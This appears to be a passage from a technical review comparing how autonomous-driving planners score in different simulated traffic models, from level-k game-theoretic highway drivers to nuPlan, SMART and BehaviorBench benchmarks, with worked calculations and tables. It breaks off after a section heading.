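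## Highway experiments: the same controllers in simple and in mixed traffic

Li and colleagues tested two highway planners in traffic made up entirely of level-0 cars, and neither had a safe-zone violation. They then tested both planners in the 10/60/30 mix, where one had a violation in almost a third of its runs with 20 cars on the road. This is the most direct evidence that a planner's test result can depend on how the background drivers make decisions, although the two kinds of traffic also differ in other ways.

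### The two planners

One planner treats driving as a Stackelberg game with three players. The test vehicle is the leader, and the two nearest cars behind it, in any lane, are the followers. The planner scores the outcome of each combination of actions as

$$U=\min(d_{\text{ahead}},\,63)+d_{\text{behind}}-v_rT-6,$$

where the distances are in metres, v_r is the speed at which the car behind is closing in, and T is how many seconds the planner looks ahead. The limit of sight is 63 metres, and 6 metres is the length of a safe zone. The planner takes the action whose score is highest if the followers respond in the worst possible way.

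This example sets T to two seconds and ignores the followers' responses. The test vehicle is 30 metres behind a slower car, and another car follows 30 metres behind at the same speed as the test vehicle. Staying in lane scores 30 + 30 − 0 − 6 = 54. The left lane is clear ahead, but a car 25 metres back is closing in at 5 m/s. Moving left scores 63 + 25 − 10 − 6 = 72, so the planner changes lanes.

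The leader-follower game exists only inside the planner, while the real cars behind run level-k policies that do not commit them to acting as followers. *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes an extreme case of this mismatch in its test plan, a run in which both cars act as leader.

The other planner uses a decision tree. It considers every sequence of two actions (7 × 7 = 49 plans) and assumes that all other cars will hold their speed and lane. It scores each plan with the same reward function that Li and colleagues used to train the level-k drivers, initially giving the first action twice the weight of the second. It then carries out the first action of the best plan and starts again.

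Two simple rules replace both planners in some situations. When there are no cars in a wide area around the test vehicle, it accelerates. When a car enters a narrower area along the test vehicle's own lane, initially 21 metres long, the test vehicle follows the level-0 rule. The planner chooses the action only in the remaining situations, so the test results also depend on these two rules.

### One violation every nine minutes

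In mixed traffic, Li and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs of 200 seconds for each number of cars, or up to 23 days of driving. With 20 cars, the decision-tree planner had a violation in 31.8% of runs. The planners had no violations among level-0 cars. If Li and colleagues tested them in as many runs there, the 3/n rule puts the true violation rate below 0.03% of runs, with 95% confidence.

A percentage of runs is hard to compare with real driving. If the risk is constant throughout a run, the average time between violations is

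$$\frac{-200}{\ln(1-0.318)}\approx 523\text{ seconds},$$

or just under nine minutes. At the speeds this simulator allows, the test vehicle covers between 9 and 14 kilometres in that time.

A violation need not be a crash, but the safe zone extends only half a metre beyond each end of a 5-metre car. American drivers cover more than 50,000 times as much distance per police-reported crash as the planner did per violation. Unreported crashes and narrow misses could explain only a small part of this gap. Either the planner drives far worse than people do or the simulated traffic is far more dangerous than a real highway, and probably both.

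The background drivers would need a tiny violation rate to resemble human drivers. Even a driver with a violation in only 1% of runs would have one every five and a half hours. The percentages therefore can't be used to predict crashes on a real road, though they may still be useful for comparing planners.

Traffic researchers have long been wary of simulated crashes. Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008), in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*, point out that traditional traffic models assume rational drivers who are programmed to avoid collisions. When collisions happen anyway, because a model is unstable or a car has no room to stop, they can't be used to explain or predict real ones. Studying safety would require a model of how people perceive and react, including their weaknesses. Li and colleagues' simulated drivers partly meet this requirement, since they judge distances roughly and overlook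 hidden cars. But their mistakes also come from the simulator's rules, such as the ban on abandoning a lane change.

### Two lane changes at once

Li and colleagues attribute many of the violations to two situations in which the test vehicle and another car change lanes at the same moment. In the first, the hidden-car conflict described earlier, the test vehicle and the car ahead both pull out. In the second, the test vehicle moves from the right lane into the middle lane while another car moves into it from the left lane, as in the two-car game but at highway speed.

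The geometry leaves little time. The lanes are 3.6 metres wide, so two cars side by side in the outer lanes start with their centres 7.2 metres apart. During the two-second lane change, each car moves sideways at 1.8 m/s. Their safe zones, each 2 metres wide, touch after

$$\frac{7.2-2}{2\times1.8}\approx1.4\text{ seconds}.$$

A human driver who noticed the other car within the first second could steer back, but no driver in this simulator can.

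The decision-tree planner cannot foresee either situation because it assumes that every other car will stay in its lane. The Stackelberg planner considers the choices of the two nearest cars behind it, but not those of the car ahead, so it might anticipate the car in the far lane if that car is slightly behind, but not if it is slightly ahead.

### Why violations fall again in dense traffic

In Li and colleagues' experiments, the violation rate rises and then falls as traffic gets denser. On a nearly empty road, the test vehicle seldom encounters another car. With more cars, there are more conflicts. In very dense traffic, cars slow down and mostly stay in their lanes, so there are few lane changes that could lead to violations.

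Li and colleagues note that real freeway crash data show the same shape. This is encouraging, but the shape would also appear in a very crude model where drivers change lanes only if a slow car is in the way and the next lane has room. If x is the chance that any stretch of lane is occupied, the chance of both is roughly x(1 − x), which is zero on an empty or full road and highest when x is one half. Any simulator in which cars overtake is likely to produce a similar curve, whether or not its drivers reason about one another.

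Traffic at the dense end of the curve also differs from a real traffic jam. Cars in this simulator cannot brake below 62 km/h, so there is no stop-and-go driving. The fall in violations must come mainly from fewer lane changes and smaller speed differences.

### Tuning the decision tree

Simulated traffic can also help developers choose a planner's settings. Li and colleagues adjusted two settings of the decision tree in traffic with 20 cars. One was the weight of the first action relative to the second, and the other was the length of the area in which the vehicle falls back on the level-0 rule. They looked for the settings that gave the highest value of

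$$R=-p_1\,c+p_2\,\frac{v-62}{98-62},$$

where c is the share of runs with a violation and v is the average speed in km/h. The weights p₁ and p₂ determine how much safety and speed count.

When only safety counted, the best settings were a weight ratio of 2.5 instead of 2 and a length of 23 metres instead of 21. The violation rate fell from 31.8% to 27.5%. With 10,000 runs at each setting, a difference this large is very unlikely to be chance. But the improvement only lengthens the average time between violations from about nine minutes to about ten. Neither setting changes the planner's assumption that nobody else will change lanes.

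The formula also shows how easily tuning can trade safety for speed. With the weights Li and colleagues tried, 0.7 for safety and 0.3 for speed, driving 1 km/h faster makes up for violations in an extra 1.2% of runs. Few people would accept that on a real road, so a developer who tunes a planner this way has to choose the weights carefully.

### A ranking that reversed

In the journal version of the experiment, the decision tree had fewer violations than the Stackelberg planner and drove faster, but needed more computing time. In an earlier conference version, *Hierarchical Reasoning Game Theory Based Approach for Evaluation and Testing* by Li, Oyler and colleagues, the Stackelberg planner had fewer collisions than the decision tree. The conference version used the same level mix, but 1,000 runs for each number of cars instead of 10,000. Its drivers had five actions instead of seven, without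 hard braking or hard acceleration, and took three seconds to change lanes instead of two.

The conference paper suggests that the Stackelberg planner did better because it treats two other cars as decision makers, while the decision tree treats none as such. The later result casts doubt on this explanation, because the planners still differed in this way when the ranking reversed. A likelier cause is how the decision tree scores its plans, which changed from discarding plans that led to collisions and adding up the distances to the car ahead in the conference version to using the full reward function, with its heavy penalty for violations, in the later one.

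### What else could explain the violations

Li and colleagues tested modified versions of planners that other researchers had published. The originals chose only when to change lanes, so Li and colleagues added braking and acceleration to let the planners cope with three slow cars side by side. They also left out some features of the original Stackelberg model, including uncertain distance measurements and delayed responses. The original decision tree worked with a lower-level controller that could help avoid collisions. In the conference paper, Li and colleagues call their versions relatively simple and present them as case studies. The high violation rates are therefore weak evidence against the published designs.

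Background cars may also cause some of the violations, because a run counts as a failure if any vehicle enters the test vehicle's safe zone, regardless of fault. As a partial check in the journal version, Li and colleagues put level-0, level-1 and level-2 test vehicles into the same 10/60/30 mix. The level-0 vehicle had the fewest violations and the level-1 vehicle the most, but all three rates were small compared with the planners' rates.

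The level-0 vehicle never changes lanes, so its low rate suggests that background cars seldom run into a car that stays in its lane. The rate is weaker evidence about shared blame when two cars change lanes at once, because the level-0 vehicle is never one of the two.

The level-1 vehicle trained only among cars that never change lanes, so the mixed traffic was as unfamiliar to it as it was to the planners. Like them, it could change lanes but could not abort a lane change. Yet it had far fewer violations, so unfamiliar traffic and the ban on aborting cannot fully explain the planners' results. Some of their violations must come from weaknesses in the planners themselves.

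The hardest problem is that simple and mixed traffic differ in several ways at once. Most cars in the mixed traffic change lanes, accelerate and consider what other drivers might do, while level-0 cars do none of these things. The experiment shows that planners can look perfect in traffic that stays in lane and do badly in traffic that doesn't, but it cannot show how much of the difference comes from strategic reasoning.

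### A control with rule-based lane changes

To separate these effects, a tester needs background cars that change lanes by a fixed rule. MOBIL is a good candidate because it works with any car-following formula, including the IDM. According to *Modeling lane-changing decisions with MOBIL*, a lane change has to pass a safety test and an incentive test. The usual form is

$$\tilde a_n\ge -b_{\text{safe}},\qquad (\tilde a_c-a_c)+p\,\bigl[(\tilde a_n-a_n)+(\tilde a_o-a_o)\bigr]>\Delta a.$$

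Here a is the acceleration that the car-following formula gives now, and ã is the acceleration it would give after the lane change. The car that wants to move is c, the car that would end up behind it is n, and the car behind it now is o. The safety test forbids a lane change that would force the new follower to brake harder than b_safe. The incentive test requires that the car's own gain in acceleration, plus the two followers' total change in acceleration multiplied by a politeness factor p, exceed a threshold Δa. At p = 0, the driver ignores the effect on others unless it is dangerous.

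In the merging scene from the beginning, the follower in the middle lane would have to brake at 8.2 m/s² if the test vehicle moved over. With b_safe set to 4 m/s², MOBIL would forbid the move. The rule accounts for other cars' accelerations, but it doesn't predict their choices.

A useful experiment would run the same planners, from the same starting positions, in four kinds of traffic:

| Background traffic | Accelerates | Changes lanes | Policy derived from reasoning about other drivers |
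|---|---|---|---|
| Level-0 cars | no | no | no |
| IDM cars that stay in lane | yes | no | no |
| IDM cars with MOBIL | yes | yes | no |
| 10/60/30 mix | yes | yes | about 90% of cars |

Comparing the two kinds of IDM traffic would show the effect of lane changes alone, and comparing MOBIL traffic with the mix would come closest to showing the effect of strategic reasoning. To make that second comparison fair, the tester should adjust the threshold and the politeness factor until MOBIL cars change lanes about as often as cars in the mix, and should match the average speeds too. Otherwise, the mix might cause more violations simply because its cars change lanes more often.

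MOBIL traffic would probably cause some violations. Two MOBIL cars on either side of an empty space would each find no follower to obstruct, and both would move in if the simulator updates them at the same moment. A MOBIL car stuck behind a slower one could also pull out just as the test vehicle behind it does. So both situations that Li and colleagues describe can arise without drivers that reason about each other. If the planners also failed in 30% of runs in MOBIL traffic, a developer could find the same weakness without training level-k drivers. A failure rate of only 2% would make the case for strategic traffic much stronger.

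The commercial simulator Vissim uses other lane-changing rules. According to PTV Group's *Applications and driving behavior parameters of lane changing*, when a car makes a free lane change, Vissim checks the desired safety distances to the cars ahead and behind in the new lane. The lane change takes three seconds by default. Users can't set the aggressiveness of free lane changes directly, but they can shorten the safety distances. A tester would have to match the duration to Li and colleagues' two seconds, because a longer lane change gives conflicts more time to develop.

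### Intersections without traffic lights

Tian, Li and colleagues extended the approach to city streets in *Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network for Autonomous Vehicle Control*, which first appeared in 2019. Their test area copies part of Los Angeles, with a four-way intersection, a roundabout and two T-junctions on about 560 metres of road. Cars drive at up to 5 m/s (18 km/h). The level-0 driver is aggressive because it treats all other cars as stationary obstacles and so plans as if none will cross its path. A level-1 driver is therefore cautious and a level-2 driver aggressive, the reverse of the highway model.

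The experiments compared two controllers. The adaptive controller estimates whether each nearby car is level 1 or level 2 and plans its best response to those levels. After each quarter-second step, it checks which level better predicted what the other car did. It then raises that level's probability P to 0.4P + 0.6 and rescales the two probabilities to add up to 100%. If it starts at 50% for each level, one action typical of level 1 raises the probability of level 1 to 62%. One action typical of level 2 then lowers it to 45%, so the controller's estimate can reverse within half a second.

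The rule-based controller follows a fixed path and adjusts only its speed. A car counts as a conflict if the car is less than 14 metres away and its expected path crosses the controller's path. The controller then picks whichever of four accelerations keeps it farthest from the nearest conflicting car. If there are no conflicts, it speeds up.

Tian and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations for each number of cars in all-level-1 traffic, all-level-2 traffic and an even mix of the two. They counted collisions and deadlocks, in which the test vehicle avoids a collision but fails to get through the area within 300 seconds. The adaptive controller had the fewest collisions and deadlocks in level-1 traffic and the most in level-2 traffic, with the mix in between. Both rates rose with the number of cars, although the collision rate rose more slowly beyond 20 cars.

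As traffic got denser, the rule-based controller's collision rate rose and then fell, much as it did on the highway, but its deadlocks kept increasing. It had fewer collisions in dense traffic because it was always giving way and often made no progress. In one run, the controller stopped inside the roundabout for a car that was still quite far away, and a level-2 car that had predicted it would keep going ran into it.

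Overall, the adaptive controller did better, but the test favoured it. It assumes that every other car is level 1 or level 2, which was true in these simulations. It also plans with the same actions, reward and time horizon as the background drivers. A fairer comparison would include drivers that fit neither level.

These tests avoid one problem of the highway experiment, because all three kinds of traffic use the same roads and actions and differ only in the drivers' levels. They show that the mix of levels alone can change a controller's results. But none of the traffic follows simple rules, so the tests can't show whether cars that follow simple rules with varying degrees of caution would have exposed the same failures.

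The choice of traffic also affected which settings looked best. Tian and colleagues varied the rule-based controller's 14-metre threshold in traffic with 15 other cars. Their scoring penalised a collision twice as much as a deadlock and rewarded higher speeds. Thresholds of 6 to 7.5 metres worked well in level-1 traffic, where the other cars almost always gave way, but caused many collisions in level-2 and mixed traffic. Thresholds of 7.5 to 11 metres were the worst in all three types of traffic, and only those from 11.5 to 13 metres worked well in all of them. A developer who tuned the controller only in level-1 traffic could easily have chosen 7 metres.

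## What changes when benchmarks replace car-following traffic

Li and colleagues tested simplified versions of two planners. Larger benchmarks now run many published planners through the same recorded scenes and change only the surrounding traffic, most of which is not strategic. Hagedorn and colleagues replaced IDM cars with the imitation model SMART. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model, which also learns from recordings and generates plausible paths by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. Only BehaviorBench, built by Distelzweig and colleagues, includes strategic traffic, in the form of self-play drivers.

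None of these benchmarks uses level-k drivers, and most of their scenes come from city streets. The results are therefore better evidence that traffic models matter than evidence of how a planner would perform on a crowded highway.

### How nuPlan scores a planner

Hagedorn and Peng both used nuPlan, in which each scene lasts 15 seconds. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) describes how nuPlan's closed-loop score is calculated. The score averages marks for time to collision, progress along the human driver's route, keeping to the speed limit and comfort, then multiplies the result by penalties. A collision the planner causes usually reduces the scene's score to zero. A planner that scores 90 in nine scenes and zero in a tenth for causing a crash averages 81.

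Dauner and colleagues also built PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that many later studies use for comparison. It never changes lanes, and it assumes that all other vehicles will keep their present speed and direction. It simulates 15 plans, combining five target speeds with three positions in the lane, and picks the best by a formula that closely resembles nuPlan's own score. If the simulation of that plan ends in a collision within two seconds, the planner brakes hard instead.

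For comparison, testers can make the test vehicle repeat the human driver's recorded path. Dauner and colleagues report that this path scores 94 in replayed traffic but only 80 in IDM traffic. The path is the same in both cases, but the IDM cars no longer do what the human was responding to, so a lower score in new traffic doesn't always mean worse driving.

### Most scores fall in imitated traffic

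Hagedorn and colleagues tested 13 planners and the replayed human path on 1,090 mostly ordinary scenes and on a hard set. For each scene type, the hard set contains the 20 scenes out of 100 in which PDM-Closed had scored lowest. The table shows some of the results. PlanTF and Diffusion Planner learned by imitating human drivers, and CaRL learned by reinforcement learning in IDM traffic.

| Test vehicle | Ordinary scenes, IDM | Ordinary scenes, SMART | Hard scenes, IDM | Hard scenes, SMART |
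|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed human | 80 | 76 | 69 | 64 |
| IDM planner | 77 | 77 | 62 | 55 |
| PDM-Closed | 93 | 89 | 76 | 74 |
| PlanTF | 77 | 72 | 59 | 58 |
| Diffusion Planner | 83 | 78 | 68 | 63 |
| CaRL | 93 | 90 | 85 | 82 |

In the ordinary scenes, every planner's score fell except the IDM planner's, which stayed the same. In the hard scenes, 12 of the 14 scores fell. Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that IDM traffic makes planners look better than they are and distorts their rankings. These figures support the first conclusion better than the second. In the ordinary scenes, CaRL moved from a tie for first place to a one-point lead, and only one pair of planners, near the bottom, changed places.

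They also conclude that imitation-trained planners lose more points in ordinary scenes and rule-based planners lose more in hard ones. On average, imitation-trained planners lost 5.2 points in the ordinary scenes and 2.8 in the hard ones, while rule-based planners lost 2.0 and 4.5. But they tested only two rule-based planners, which is too few to support a general rule, and in the hard scenes one lost seven points while the other lost two.

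In lane changes and at the start of turns, scores fell less than in other scenes or even rose, because SMART cars respond to vehicles in neighbouring lanes and IDM cars don't. The IDM planner gained up to 12% in some types of scene. When it drives among IDM cars, neither it nor the other cars react to a vehicle in the next lane until that vehicle appears ahead of them.

### Thirty lane changes

The scenes most relevant to a crowded highway are 30 lane changes from the interPlan benchmark. interPlan adds vehicles to recorded scenes to create low, medium and high traffic density, with ten scenes at each. The last row of the table shows the average across all 13 planners.

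| Planner | Low, IDM | Low, SMART | Medium, IDM | Medium, SMART | High, IDM | High, SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 61 | 62 | 62 | 54 | 62 | 46 |
| PlanCNN (imitation) | 46 | 56 | 68 | 12 | 61 | 0 |
| PlanTF | 50 | 34 | 41 | 37 | 74 | 42 |
| Diffusion Planner | 40 | 21 | 21 | 40 | 16 | 27 |
| CaRL | 63 | 69 | 38 | 49 | 66 | 29 |
| Average of 13 | 45 | 45 | 44 | 38 | 49 | 26 |

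In IDM traffic, the average changed little with crowding and was slightly higher in the densest scenes, but in SMART traffic it fell from 45 to 26 as crowding increased. A developer who tested only in IDM traffic would have missed the effect of crowding on lane changes.

Each density has only ten scenes, so a single scene can move a planner's score by up to ten points, and many of the smaller differences mean little. But PlanCNN's fall from 61 to 0 is too large to dismiss. To average 61 among IDM cars, it must have scored above zero in at least seven of the ten scenes, yet it scored zero in all ten among SMART cars. Two other imitation-trained planners also dropped to zero. CaRL fell from 66 to 29, which Hagedorn and colleagues link to its training in IDM traffic.

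PDM-Closed lost less, but it cannot change lanes. Like the level-2 driver in the two-car game, it avoids the conflict by staying in its lane. That may often be the right decision, since Hagedorn and colleagues consider many lane changes in the densest traffic nearly impossible. But the score doesn't show whether a planner sensibly decided to wait or had no other option.

SMART traffic may also be less aggressive than the human traffic it imitates. To make the tests repeatable, Hagedorn and colleagues always chose the most probable next motion for each vehicle. A cut-in that recorded drivers would make only once in a hundred similar situations would therefore never occur in the simulation. Their software also allows random choices, but they left testing them for later work.

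### Opposite results on the same hard scenes

Peng and colleagues ran many of the same planners on the same hard scenes and got very different results. PDM-Closed fell from 75.2 in IDM traffic to 67.3 in nuPlan-R, while PlanTF rose from 60.3 to 73.4. They conclude that nuPlan-R is fairer to learned planners because its traffic interacts more realistically.

However, the replayed human path also rose, from 68.8 to 85.9. This path cannot respond to other vehicles, so its 17-point gain can't come from better interaction. It probably rose because many vehicles in nuPlan-R still follow the recording. The program gives each vehicle an interaction score based on its distance from the test vehicle and their differences in speed and direction. Only the vehicles with the highest scores react, and the rest repeat what they did around the human driver. Peng and colleagues chose this design to save computing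 time and to keep the simulated traffic from drifting away from real traffic.

A planner that imitates people is often close to where the human driver was at each moment, so recorded vehicles tend to leave room for it. PDM-Closed is more likely to be elsewhere. To test this explanation, the next table adds the scores that *Driving is a Game* reports for the same hard scenes with fully replayed traffic.

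| Planner | IDM | SMART | nuPlan-R | Full replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 75.2 | 74 | 67.3 | 65.1 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules plus learning) | 76.1 | 72 | 67.4 | 66.0 |
| PlanTF | 60.3 | 58 | 73.4 | 69.7 |
| Diffusion Planner | 68.8 | 63 | 75.7 | 76.0 |

For all four planners, the nuPlan-R score is within four points of the full-replay score but about 7 to 13 points from the IDM score. This would explain why Peng and colleagues disagree with Hagedorn and colleagues, whose SMART model controls the surrounding traffic without mixing reacting and replayed vehicles as nuPlan-R does. But the two models also differ in other ways, so the scores don't prove that the mixture causes the disagreement. A direct test would be to let every vehicle in nuPlan-R react and see whether the replayed human path still gains 17 points.

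The change in ranking is also weak evidence about crashes. Peng and colleagues report how often each planner scored above zero, meaning it avoided serious failures such as at-fault collisions. PDM-Closed did so in 80.9% of the hard scenes and PlanTF in 79.4%. Dividing the average scores by these rates gives about 83 points per successful scene for PDM-Closed and 92 for PlanTF. PlanTF therefore ranked higher because it scored more in its successful scenes, even though it failed slightly more often.

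### Does the scoring favour imitation?

Another possible explanation is that the scoring rewards planners for resembling the recorded driver. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* with their own planner, which chooses its path by weighing driving rules in order of priority and follows the human path only loosely. They ran it in 150 scenes with IDM traffic and checked it against 25 rules.

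Two of the rules measure how far the vehicle is from where the human was at the same moment, and one counts a violation at 2.4 metres, less than the width of a typical lane. The replayed human scores 100% on both by definition. The planner scored 10.1 percentage points lower than the human on these two rules, but only 0.04 points lower on average on 16 rules about safety and traffic law. On all 25 rules, it lost to the human in 44 scenes and won in 32, while on the 16 safety and traffic rules alone, it lost in 30 and won in 34.

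The planner nearly tied with the human on safety, but it kept to the speed limit 2.3 points less often and stayed on the drivable surface 2.1 points less often. It did better on rules such as following distance. Still, a planner can lose marks for choosing a different path even when that path is just as safe.

Hajieghrary and colleagues suggest that this bias partly explains the score changes that Hagedorn and Peng found. They argue that the human path becomes harder to follow as traffic reacts more, which leads to more violations of rules based on that path. This is unlikely to explain the nuPlan results because, by their own analysis, nuPlan's closed-loop score contains no such rule. The score counts progress along the human's route but doesn't require the vehicle to be in the same place at the same time as the human. The argument also doesn't fit nuPlan-R, where the human path scored much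 higher than in IDM traffic. Hajieghrary and colleagues tested the idea only with IDM cars, so they have no direct evidence about learned traffic.

The recordings can still favour imitation in nuPlan-R, but they probably do so through the replayed vehicles rather than through the scoring.

### Eight kinds of traffic

BehaviorBench lets testers compare strategic traffic with the other kinds in the same scenes. Distelzweig and colleagues selected 1,000 highly interactive scenes from Waymo's recordings and another 1,000 at random. A planner scores zero in a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its destination. Otherwise its score depends on comfort, direction within the lane and distance from the lane's centre.

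The table shows results for the interactive scenes. The self-play planner was trained with a simple reward for reaching its destination without crashing or leaving the road. The first kind of self-play traffic consists of copies of this planner. The aggressive, normal and cautious drivers come from a separate self-play policy whose reward weights the tester can set.

| Background traffic | Strategic | PDM-Closed | Self-play planner | SMART as planner |
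|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | no | 24.0 | 46.7 | 27.7 |
| Replay | no | 20.6 | 38.8 | 37.7 |
| SMART | no | 30.4 | 48.5 | 36.2 |
| Self-play copies | yes | 29.1 | 59.5 | 33.3 |
| Aggressive self-play | yes | 34.0 | 58.4 | 34.9 |
| Normal self-play | yes | 29.6 | 54.1 | 33.2 |
| Cautious self-play | yes | 16.5 | 44.3 | 21.5 |
| Mix of the three styles | yes | 24.6 | 51.5 | 29.5 |

Strategic traffic was sometimes easier than IDM traffic. All three planners scored higher among self-play copies than among IDM cars, although only the self-play planner had trained with the copies. They also did better in aggressive traffic than in IDM traffic, and worst or nearly worst in cautious traffic. Aggressive drivers get out of the way instead of blocking the road as cautious ones do. The simulator exaggerates this difference because it removes vehicles when they reach their destinations, so fast drivers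 soon leave an emptier road. On a real highway, a fast car would still be on the road and might compete for the same gap.

The traffic model greatly affected the three planners' scores, but not which planner came first in each set of scenes. In all eight kinds of traffic, the self-play planner won in the interactive scenes and PDM-Closed won in the random scenes. The selection of scenes therefore mattered more than the traffic model for choosing between these planners.

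The results also help explain the disagreement over nuPlan. In both the interactive and the random scenes, SMART, which learned by imitation, got its best score as a planner in replayed traffic, while the self-play planner got its worst. BehaviorBench doesn't score how closely a planner follows the human path, so these results are further evidence that replayed vehicles favour planners that imitate.

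BehaviorBench also supports the finding that the effect of SMART traffic depends on the scene. When Distelzweig and colleagues replaced IDM with SMART, all five planners they tested scored higher in the interactive scenes and lower in the random ones. The higher scores match the better results that Hagedorn and colleagues saw in lane changes and turns, but not their results in the densest lane changes, where there was often no space to move into.

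### Has the self-play planner learned only its own traffic?

The self-play planner caused a collision in 0.5% of the interactive scenes when it drove among copies of itself. The rate was 4.0% among IDM cars and 21.2% among replayed cars, which cannot brake for it. After 100 billion training steps, the rate in IDM traffic was still roughly ten times the rate in self-play traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that self-play planners overfit, meaning they adapt too closely to the drivers they trained with.

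Part of the difference, however, comes from the traffic. SMART had never trained with self-play drivers, yet as a planner it caused collisions in 3.5% of scenes with them, compared with 14.3% of scenes with IDM cars. PDM-Closed's rate was also lower, at 0.9% compared with 1.7%. Self-play traffic seems to be easier to avoid hitting, whichever planner drives the test vehicle. The self-play planner still had the largest proportional gain, so its familiarity with this traffic probably accounts for some of the tenfold gap too.

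The self-play planner's familiarity with other drivers also extends beyond exact copies of itself. It caused collisions in only 0.9% of scenes among the aggressive drivers, which use a different network and different rewards. A useful test would be to put it among drivers from a second training run with the same reward, as Cui and colleagues did with their Hanabi players. More frequent collisions would be clearer evidence that each run produces its own driving conventions.

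In IDM traffic, the planner failed mostly by running out of time or being in a collision that the scoring rules blamed on someone else. It reached its destination in 80.2% of scenes, compared with 96.9% when it drove among copies of itself. It had an at-fault collision or left the road in only 4.4% of scenes, and the other failures made up the remaining 15%. A planner used to brisk traffic may get stuck behind slower cars.

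Distelzweig and colleagues reduced collisions by combining the two approaches. Their hybrid planner uses PDM-Closed's plans whenever at least one is acceptable, and otherwise evaluates the self-play policy's eight most likely actions. In IDM traffic, it caused collisions in only 0.5% of the interactive scenes, but it reached its destination in 66.7% of them, fewer than the self-play planner alone. Some of the extra safety therefore came from making less progress.

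### A planner that expects others to respond

*Driving is a Game* asks whether a planner benefits from reasoning about how other drivers will respond to it. Its planner starts with 128 possible paths for the test vehicle and five predicted paths for each surrounding vehicle. Each path has a weight, which the planner changes over ten rounds to approximate a Nash equilibrium. In every round, each vehicle in turn shifts weight towards the paths that do best against the others' current weights:

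$$w_{\text{new}} = w\,e^{cR}.$$

The reward R is higher for progress and comfort and lower for paths that collide with other vehicles' likely paths or come too close to them. Each surrounding vehicle has a confidence c between 0 and 1, which rises when the game's predictions of that vehicle's recent motion have been more accurate than the original forecast.

Suppose a car in the next lane might either hold its speed or ease off. The two paths start with equal weights, and easing off earns 1 more in every round. With c = 1, the planner's odds in favor of easing off after ten rounds are e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1. With c = 0.1, they are only 2.7 to 1. If a driver has not been behaving as the game predicts, the planner therefore still gives substantial weight to the possibility that the driver won't yield.

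The best comparison is with a planner that chooses from the same kind of paths but assumes other vehicles will keep a constant speed and direction. The table gives nuPlan scores for both.

| Scenes | Traffic | Without the game | With the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen | IDM | 92.5 | 90.9 |
| Randomly chosen | SMART | 89.5 | 86.5 |
| Hard | IDM | 80.8 | 79.6 |
| Hard | SMART | 75.0 | 75.7 |
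| 30 lane changes | IDM | 84.1 | 81.2 |
| 30 lane changes | SMART | 63.4 | 70.0 |

The game lowered the lane-change score among IDM cars and raised it among SMART cars. This makes sense because a planner gains nothing by planning for a car to make room if that car doesn't respond to traffic in the next lane. In fully replayed traffic, where no car can respond, the game-playing planner scored 73.0 on the hard scenes, its lowest result on that set.

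The forecasts may also explain part of the difference. The game starts from a model trained on human driving, and that model predicts IDM cars poorly. A second version of the planner first discards any path that would cause a collision if the other vehicles kept their current speed and direction. It scored 84.5 on the lane changes in IDM traffic, about the same as the planner without the game.

SMART cars don't reason about the test vehicle, so the planner's assumption that they choose their best response to it is wrong. Where the game still helps, it may be because these cars often react as people do. The gain of 6.6 points is also uncertain. Each of the 30 scenes can change the average by up to 3.3 points, so two more successful lane changes could account for the whole gain.

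## Whether the simulated drivers behave like people

A planner's score depends on the traffic around it, so a tester needs to know which simulated drivers most resemble real ones. A simulated driver that reasons strategically can respond perfectly to what it expects other drivers to do and still accelerate, brake or change lanes in ways no person would. Researchers have therefore compared simulated drivers with recordings of real traffic. More recently, they have also tested how simulated drivers respond when the test vehicle does something that isn't in the recording.

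### Comparing level-k drivers with 4,003 real ones

Albaba and Yildiz compared their level-k drivers with recordings from two US highways. One covers 15 minutes of morning traffic on US-101, with 2,168 drivers, and the other 15 minutes of evening traffic on I-80, with 1,835. They examined each driver separately:

1. Sort the recorded drive into situations, defined by the driver's lane and the distances and relative speeds of up to nine nearby cars.
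2. For each situation that occurred at least three times, count how often the driver took each of the seven actions.
3. Compare these frequencies with the probabilities in the trained policy.
4. Count the situation as a success unless a statistical test rejects the policy.

The share of successes is the driver's success rate. The comparison in step 3 uses a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest difference between two running totals:

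$$D=\max_x\,|H(x)-S(x)|.$$

H(x) is the sum of the policy's probabilities for the first x actions on a list, and S(x) is the sum of the driver's frequencies for the same actions.

Suppose the list contains only braking, holding speed and accelerating, and the policy gives them probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%. A driver who met the situation three times braked twice and held speed once. After the first action, the cumulative totals are 20% for the policy and 67% for the driver, so D is 47 percentage points. Three actions drawn at random from the policy would produce a difference at least this large about 13% of the time. Albaba and Yildiz reject a policy only if this figure is below 5%, so the situation counts as a success, even though the driver braked more than three times as often as the policy would.

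They tested both versions of their level-k drivers, one using exact distances and speeds and the other using broad categories. For comparison, they tested a uniform policy, which picks each of the seven actions equally often. The table shows average success rates. The rates for the uniform policy are calculated from the published leads.

| Road | Level-k drivers observe | Minimum visits | Level-k | Uniform | Lead (points) |
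|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-101 | exact values | 3 | 76.7% | 34.0% | 42.7 |
| US-101 | exact values | 5 | 72.7% | 20.5% | 52.2 |
| US-101 | categories | 3 | 40.2% | 34.0% | 6.2 |
| I-80 | exact values | 3 | 71.5% | 14.9% | 56.7 |
| I-80 | exact values | 5 | 64.5% | 6.3% | 58.1 |
| I-80 | categories | 3 | 46.4% | 14.9% | 31.6 |

The I-80 results are a more independent check than the US-101 results, because Albaba and Yildiz used the US-101 recordings to choose the distance categories and the strength of each acceleration. They did not train the drivers on either set of recordings.

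Replacing broad categories with exact observations raised the success rate by 36 percentage points on US-101 and 25 on I-80, with the same levels of reasoning and the same reward. With categories, the level-k drivers barely beat random choice on US-101. Li and colleagues' simulator also uses broad categories, so the better results from exact observations offer it little support.

### What a success means

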